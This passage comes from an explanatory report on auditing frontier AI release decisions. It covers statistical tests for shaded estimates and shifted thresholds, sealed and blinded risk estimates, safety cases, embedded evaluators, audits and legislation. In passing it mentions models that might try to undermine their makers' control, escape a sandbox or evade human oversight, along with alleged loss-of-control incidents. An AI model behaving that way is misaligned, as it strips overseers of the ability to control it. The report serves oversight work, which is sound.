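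Even the better method can be wrong if thresholds vary for a legitimate reason that happens to correlate with race. For example, if officers searched more readily at night and stopped more black drivers at night, black drivers would face a lower average threshold without any discrimination. Similarly, an AI company might accept more risk for models that defend against cyberattacks, and those models might also tend to be its flagships.

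Outcome data for AI have two further weaknesses. First, catastrophes are rare enough that a company could release dozens of models, each with a 5% risk, without an incident. Second, popular models have more users and more people looking for problems, so reports of harm may be more common for flagship models even if they are no more dangerous.

### Separating mistaken beliefs from unusual preferences

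When nobody recorded a risk estimate, an auditor may still want to know whether a decision-maker misjudged the risks or cared about different things. The decisions alone can't show which, because a low estimate and a high limit on acceptable risk lead to the same choices. Rambachan works out what else an auditor would have to know, using New York City judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial.

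Judges in New York are supposed to consider only whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, but they may differ in how harmful they think it is to jail people before trial. They may also have learned things in the courtroom that aren't in the official record.

The method starts with a judge who consistently applies one risk limit, releasing defendants whose risk seems to be below it and detaining those above it. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, the released defendants can't be riskier on average than the detained ones, whatever the limit is and whatever private information the judge has. If the released defendants are riskier, the judge could do better by detaining some of them and releasing some of the detained defendants.

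Rambachan needs two assumptions to turn this into a test. The first is that only certain characteristics, chosen by the researcher, can affect how much risk the judge will accept. The test compares only defendants who share those characteristics. If a judge might be more lenient towards younger people, for instance, the test compares young defendants with other young defendants. The remaining characteristics, such as a history of missed court dates, are assumed to affect only the judge's view of the risk. Without an assumption like this, the test can never find a mistake, because any strange decision could reflect a special preference about that particular defendant.

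The second assumption concerns missing outcomes, since nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have appeared in court. New York assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. Suppose a lenient judge releases 95 out of 100 defendants, and 15 of them miss court. If the other five would also have missed it, the total would be 20. A strict judge with a similar hundred releases 60, and 6 miss court. So at most 14 of the 40 detained, or 35%, would have missed court.

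Now suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants of the same age and race but with worse records, and 45% of them miss court. That rate is higher than the highest possible rate for the 40 in jail. If the judge's beliefs were accurate, no single risk limit could justify both releasing this group and jailing the 40.

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013 and found that at least 20% of them made systematic prediction mistakes. These judges reacted too little to the difference in risk between predictably safe and predictably dangerous defendants. The figure is a lower bound because the test identifies only judges whose decisions no permitted preference could explain.

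Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, explain that a judge may fail the test either because the judge made mistakes or because the researcher was wrong about which characteristics affect the judge's preferences. Their example is a defendant's family circumstances, which the data don't include. If these affected both the risk of missing court and how harmful the judge thought detention would be, a sensible judge could look mistaken. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore ran the test assuming in turn that judges' preferences depended on no characteristics, on race, on race and age, and on race and the seriousness of the charge, and the main finding held up.

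The test also needs a great deal of data. Each of the 25 judges heard at least 5,000 cases, and together they heard 243,118. Even so, the researchers couldn't match defendants on every recorded characteristic, because that would have split the full sample of 569,265 cases into 134,062 groups of about four cases each. They used a statistical model to sort defendants into ten levels of predicted risk instead.

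For AI releases, the assumption about preferences would be the hardest to agree on. A company might accept more risk for models that will earn more money. If the auditor allows revenue to affect the company's preferences, those decisions are not mistakes, because the company understood the risk and chose to take it. But this may be the distortion the public worries about. A company can have accurate beliefs and consistent preferences and still break its declared limit whenever a product is valuable enough.

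### What a developer with a dozen releases a year could do

Most of these methods come from fields with hundreds or millions of decisions, while a frontier developer might make a dozen major releases in a year.

| Method | Records needed | What a dozen releases a year would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing decisions with estimates | Original estimates, the declared limit, decisions and reasons | Useful from the first release |
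| Fitting the implied threshold | Estimates for released and withheld models | After one year, a range as wide as 0.8% to 8% |
| Looking just under the limit | Exact results and pass marks | Too few risk estimates, but possibly enough individual test results |
| Comparing outcomes | Incidents, with the number of users and how the company looked for problems | Possible for minor incidents, not for catastrophes |
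| Separating beliefs from preferences | Thousands of comparable cases and some random assignment | Not feasible |

Comparing decisions with estimates is the obvious place to start, because each case is informative by itself and a pattern can emerge fairly quickly. Suppose a company's leaders depart from their assessors' recommendations six times in a year and choose the less cautious option every time. If departures in either direction were equally likely, all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time. The leaders might have a good reason, such as knowing that their assessors are always too cautious. In that case, they should be able to point to past estimates that turned out too high.

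A developer makes more decisions than it has public releases, because it also has to decide about training and internal use. A dozen models a year with three recorded decisions each would provide 36 cases, although decisions about the same model aren't independent and may involve different limits. A regulator could get a larger sample by pooling records from several companies, but a pooled threshold could hide one careless company among several careful ones.

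Individual tests provide the most cases to examine, since a company may run hundreds on a single model, many with a pass mark. If scores often fall just on the passing side of that mark, an independent team could repeat a random selection of the tests, as the engineers in Gujarat did. The team's pay and future work shouldn't depend on what it finds.

The first two methods need numerical estimates of the risk of a defined harm, made before each decision and recorded alongside a declared limit. No frontier developer appears to have published such records. Companies publish test scores and conclusions, such as that they could not rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI may have some of the estimates internally, since its Frontier Governance Framework calls for estimates of this kind.

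In the meantime, outsiders can make a cruder check by comparing a company's published conclusions with what it did next. The companies took precautions after all five capability findings on Claude Opus 4, Claude Mythos 5 and Astra. This is mildly reassuring, but companies that ignored one finding in five would still act on five in a row about a third of the time. The comparison also can't show whether the companies skewed the findings.

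To make better tests possible, a developer would have to keep several things for every model:

- each version of the risk estimate, with its date, its range, the assessors' names and the reason for any change
- the exact wording of the limit on the day of the decision
- every test run, including failures and repeats
- the decision, any conditions attached to it, and the reasons for departing from the estimate or the assessors' advice
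- later incidents, along with how many people used the model and how the company looked for problems

The records should include models that the company withheld or abandoned, and every entry should have a date that nobody can alter afterwards. If an estimate fell from 1.5% to 0.9%, an auditor needs to know whether it fell after a new safeguard passed its tests or after someone announced a launch date.

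## Checking a single release decision for distortion

A frontier developer makes too few major releases for most statistical tests, so anyone who suspects a biased decision usually has to examine that decision on its own. The basic method is to work out, before the company's leaders decide, what its risk estimate and risk limit require, and then compare that with what the leaders do. Any difference is a distortion. Finding its source takes dated records and, ideally, tests of the assessors.

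### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to release a model that might help criminals attack a power grid, and has declared that it will accept at most a 1% risk.

Before anyone has test results, the company writes down what the limit means. The harm is an attack that uses the model and does at least $1 billion in damage, even if another model would have worked as well. The period is the 12 months after release. The estimate applies to the model as customers will get it, with its safeguards.

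The company also commits to a scoring rule for counting retries and cheating in tests and for turning several estimates into one decision. Here, it will release the model only if its own assessors' median estimate and an outside team's estimate are both below 1%.

Five assessors who will have no part in the decision then study the test results, and each writes down an estimate without seeing the others'. They leave the estimates with someone outside the team or publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the estimates. They can discuss their reasons afterwards and revise their figures, but the originals stay in the record.

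The outside team gets the same test results but not the internal estimates, and writes its own attack scenarios. A compliance officer applies the scoring rule to both the internal and outside estimates and files the result before the leaders meet. The leaders record their own decision. If it differs from the officer's result, they have to give written reasons before the release.

| Day | Event | Entry in the record |
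|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company fixes its limit and scoring rule | Both estimates must be below 1% |
| 20 | Internal assessors seal their estimates | 0.6%, 0.8%, 1.2%, 1.5% and 2% (median 1.2%) |
| 24 | The outside team seals its estimate | 3% |
| 25 | The compliance officer applies the rule | Hold, or add safeguards and estimate again |
| 27 | The company announces a launch on day 40 | The date, and who chose it |
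| 40 | The company releases the model | Reasons for departing from the hold |

### What the gap can reveal

The best clues are the changes between day 25 and day 40. Suppose that on day 33 three assessors lower their figures, from 1.2% to 0.9%, from 1.5% to 0.9% and from 2% to 1%, without citing a new test, and the internal median becomes 0.9%. Lowering the figures without new evidence suggests a shaded estimate. The company would still need the outside team to lower its estimate from 3% to below 1%, which is harder to arrange.

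Alternatively, the company could leave the estimates unchanged and rewrite the limit. It might announce that the 1% limit covers only risk beyond what rival models already pose, which it puts at 0.5%. The internal median would then count as 0.7% and pass. The outside estimate would count as 2.5% and still fail, so the company would also have to amend the scoring rule to make that estimate advisory. Two amendments in a fortnight, both favouring release, look much more like shifting the threshold than clarifying the rules.

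If the estimates and the limit both stay as they were and the model goes out anyway, the leaders have overridden the rule.

Each pattern can also have an innocent explanation:

| Pattern in the record | Points to | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates fall after the launch date appears | Shaded estimate | Assessors found a real mistake | Have the outside team verify the correction and look for mistakes in the other direction |
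| The limit or scoring rule changes after day 25 | Shifted threshold | The old wording misdescribed the danger | Apply the new wording to earlier models and see whether the results make sense |
| Neither changes, but the model goes out | Override | Leaders knew something the assessors didn't | Ask for the evidence, and compare the stated reason with later events |
| Sealed internal estimates are far below the outside one | Shading before day 20 | The outside team knew less, or defined the harm differently | Compare the two estimates step by step |

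The gap between 1.2% and 3% is weak evidence of shading. A factor of 2.5 is small compared with the 200-fold spread among Parry and colleagues' forecasters. The two teams may not even disagree. If the outsiders mistakenly estimated the risk over two years, their 3% is equivalent to about 1.5% a year.

Small revisions near the limit are hard to judge too. By Bayes' theorem, an assessor can honestly lower a risk estimate from 1.2% to 0.9% on evidence that is only about a third more likely if the release is harmless than if it isn't, and one decent test of a new filter could provide that evidence. Lowering the estimate from 3% to 1% takes evidence about three times as likely if the release is harmless. The procedure is therefore most useful when the original estimate is far above the company's limit, and its results are more open to dispute when the estimate is close.

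### Testing the assessors

Sealing an estimate prevents later changes, but assessors who know the launch date can still skew their figures beforehand. In the example, the company avoids this by choosing the date after the estimates are sealed. A company that already has a date could try to keep it from the assessors.

Medical researchers have measured the bias that this kind of blinding prevents. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) covers 21 trials in which two sets of assessors judged the same outcome, but only one set knew which treatment each patient had received. On average, the assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%. A bias of that size could easily move a risk estimate from 1.2% to below a 1% limit. Blinding an outside team is easier than blinding an AI company's own staff, most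 of whom will have heard about the launch.

A company could also give the same file to two groups of assessors and describe the commercial situation differently to each. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) ran a very similar experiment in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score how dangerous offenders were from the same case files, and led each expert to believe that either the prosecution or the defence had hired them. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, and the difference was larger on the scale that left more to their judgment. Estimating the risk from a new AI model leaves even more to judgment than either scale did.

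The difficulty is finding enough assessors. If they vary as much as the five in the example, a company would need about nine in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a launch date's effect if it halved the estimates, and about 45 in each if it cut them by a quarter. A cut of only a quarter brought the median from 1.2% to 0.9%. A company could reach these numbers by pooling results from several old files, which would also avoid having to mislead its staff about a real launch.

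Using separate assessors for each step of a scenario, as Koessler and colleagues suggested, also helps explain disagreements. Suppose the internal estimate of 1.2% comes from a 30% chance that a capable group tries, a 20% chance that it gets past the safeguards and a 20% chance that the attack then succeeds. The outside team agrees about the first and last steps but puts the chance of getting past the safeguards at 50%, which gives 3%. The two teams disagree only about the safeguards, which the company can pay to test further. There appears to be no experiment on whether splitting an estimate reduces shading.

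The last check is to log dissent. Any assessor who disagrees with the decision can write a short objection, which goes to the people with final authority. Before the Challenger launch, engineers' objections never reached the people who had that authority. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal process for staff to file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel reviews. Evidence that such a log improves decisions is hard to find.

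OpenAI included dissents in its proposal for training runs, and it also has a channel for complaints. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* bans retaliation and describes an Integrity Line, opened in 2024, that lets employees report anonymously. This channel suits someone who suspects a breach of law or policy. An assessor who thinks an estimate of 0.9% should have been 2% has no breach to report, and needs a place in the decision file to record the disagreement.

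No frontier developer appears to have published a test of its own assessors along any of these lines.

### Safety cases

A safety case is the closest equivalent in current practice to the file in the example. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case's argument to a given context, so a case for internal use wouldn't cover a public release. The writer starts with a main claim, such as that a training run is very unlikely to produce a model that escapes its sandbox, and breaks it into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence. A reviewer can then question a particular step in the argument, such as whether the sandbox tests were realistic.

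*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. A safety case therefore needs a risk threshold that someone has set outside the case itself. Without one, its writers can choose the threshold while arguing that the model meets it, and a reviewer can't separate the risk estimate from the threshold.

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal to require safety cases for training runs would apply directly to an early go/no-go decision. But without a numerical limit, a compliance officer couldn't derive the right decision from the safety case, and someone could only judge whether its argument was convincing.

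The early timing is an advantage. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers have usually seen only a model's final version, shortly before release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on company procedures that testing the model alone would not reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use.

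### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside a company with access to its unpublished information. Anthropic promised to host such assessors, and on 12 September 2026 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
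|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their makers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, speaking only to staff whom OpenAI authorises |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A single run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
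| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These organisations will see far more than outsiders normally do. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. By comparison, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents.

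OpenAI keeps considerable control over what the assessors see and publish. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports. thezvi notes that Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

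The assessors can at least describe these restrictions in public. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to do so an essential part of the agreement. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and equipment, and will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. If OpenAI refused to show how an estimate had changed after a launch date, readers might learn of the refusal even without seeing the estimate.

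Critics immediately complained that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly walking back. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

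Some of these critics have disputes with OpenAI. The company dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, and the parent organisation of Mother Jones is suing it over copyright. But the central complaint doesn't depend on these critics, because Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

For release decisions, the scope of the assessments matters more than the assessors' access. The four assessments cover the evidence behind a decision but not the decision itself. As thezvi points out, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor might find that a test was poor without learning whether OpenAI's leaders relied on it. This may change in early 2027, when OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, that would include information on how test results inform release decisions.

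Timing could weaken it further. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors included time to fix findings before publication. That delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but if the finding is that OpenAI misapplied its own limit, the public might not learn of it until after the release.

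### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic started earlier and has gone further. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, published on 18 September 2026, it said that embedded evaluators should be able to follow the decisions that govern how it builds and deploys models, and to verify that it keeps its safety commitments. That description covers the go/no-go decision.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which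 METR may question in public.

Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also paying Accenture, although Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat experiment, in which payment from a central fund was one of the changes, supports that view.

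METR's first results, released on 5 November, include its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A reviewer who asked only whether the models were dangerous would have missed this difference over the threshold.

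Calling a crossing "plausible" is a weak claim, and METR's doubt doesn't show that Anthropic shaded or shifted anything. But under a rule-out standard, a plausible crossing is enough to trigger a response, so the disagreement could matter even if both sides are right about the risk. The review also came out nearly four months after the date it concerned, too late to affect what Anthropic did with those models in July.

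Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, so honest reviewers might have drawn different conclusions from it.

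For its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the company's February report, METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, along with five passages missing from the public version. Such a draft is especially useful for detecting softened estimates, because comparing it with the final text can show whether criticism was removed before publication.

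### Audits and legal duties

Many researchers would like to replace these negotiated arrangements with regular audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders verify companies' safety claims and check whether the companies follow their own policies, the law and industry standards. Auditors would examine both models and how companies make safety decisions, and could read governance records and interview staff. Such an audit would cover the release decision, because the auditor could compare the risk limit, the risk estimate and the approval.

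Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. For now, an auditor could catch an override or a rewritten limit much more easily than estimates that assessors had shaded before anyone wrote them down.

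The proposal also addresses the auditors' incentives. Companies would have to disclose financial ties and couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A supervisory body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the contributors work for organisations that would probably carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a stake in the proposal. They also have direct experience of what companies refuse to show.

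Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that governments, academics and civil society should be involved earlier, by helping to set the thresholds with a margin for uncertainty. They also argue that companies' response plans must include refusing to release a model. They were troubled that Google alone had chosen its threshold for cyberattacks, judged whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached it and decided how to respond. An independent threshold would also protect against a company setting a lax threshold and then following it.

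Existing and proposed laws mostly concern evidence. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's AI Act. The framework applies to the company's released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might evade human oversight, so it only partly covers decisions about internal use. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules on their independence. These measures would make audits more trustworthy but would not give auditors any say over releases.

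The Illinois AI bill SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature in May 2026, according to CIO Dive. A state law constrains the release decision only if it sets an acceptable level of risk or lets someone stop a release. If it only requires a company to publish a framework or hire an auditor, the company still decides whether to release.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes beyond disclosure and covers the release decision itself. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI did in 2025, commit to define in advance what risks they will accept, and to proceed with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria and decides whether it has met them. A regulator could use the sealed estimates to test that judgment, which it would mostly have to take on trust if it had only the company's final report.

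OpenAI also prefers to keep evidence separate from the release decision in American law. An article reposted on longform.social reports that the company has proposed compulsory federal evaluation of the most capable models before release, without giving regulators the power to block a release. This would supply the independent estimate in the example, but none of the steps after it. If the government's evaluators arrived at 3%, the company could still release the model, although it would have a harder time explaining why.

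### Objections to the procedure

People can follow a procedure like this on paper and learn nothing from it. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who compiled the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the dangers that destroyed it. Brundage and colleagues fear that AI audits could also become a checkbox exercise. A company can guard against this by planting errors in the file, as Murray and colleagues did, and seeing whether its reviewers object.

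Written estimates can also leak or end up in court. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A company in that position has good reason to worry about a document in which its own assessor puts the risk of disaster at 2%. The procedure could therefore distort the estimates itself, because the company's lawyers may encourage vaguer language or assessors may soften their figures without being told to.

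Leaving the sealed estimates with an outside body would make them harder to alter, but a court could still obtain them. Legislators could give honest estimates some legal protection, but this would make it harder to hold a reckless company to account. If a company releases a model without writing down the risk, the public is exposed to the same risk as if it had.

The procedure takes time, and delaying a release loses some of its benefit. With the earlier values, a safe release is worth 1 and a harmful one is worth −99. Suppose the checks delay every release enough to lose 2% of the benefit. Holding back a model with a 3% risk avoids an expected loss of 2, so the checks break even if they stop one such model in every 100. If the models they stop carry only a 1.2% risk, they have to stop one in ten. Full checks are therefore hard to justify for a minor update and easy to justify for a model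 that might be far over the limit. The company can also do much of the work alongside testing it would do anyway.

The most serious objection is that an auditor may mistake good judgment for bias. Suppose one company in five shades its risk estimates downward, and that unexplained cuts to the estimate after a launch announcement occur in 40% of decisions at those companies and 10% of decisions at honest ones. An auditor who sees such a cut should raise their estimate of the chance of shading from 20% to 50%. That is ample reason to ask questions, but an auditor who accused the company in every such case would be wrong half the time.

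Leaders also need to be able to depart from the rule, because no limit written months earlier can anticipate everything. For example, defenders might urgently need a model to repair a flaw that criminals are already exploiting. A written reason lets others judge the departure, especially if the leaders also state what would have made them hold the model back. If the reason would justify every release, as "our rivals are close behind" would, the company isn't applying a limit. An auditor can examine the evidence for a reason specific to this model, such as a newly discovered flaw that it can fix, and later check whether the leaders were right.
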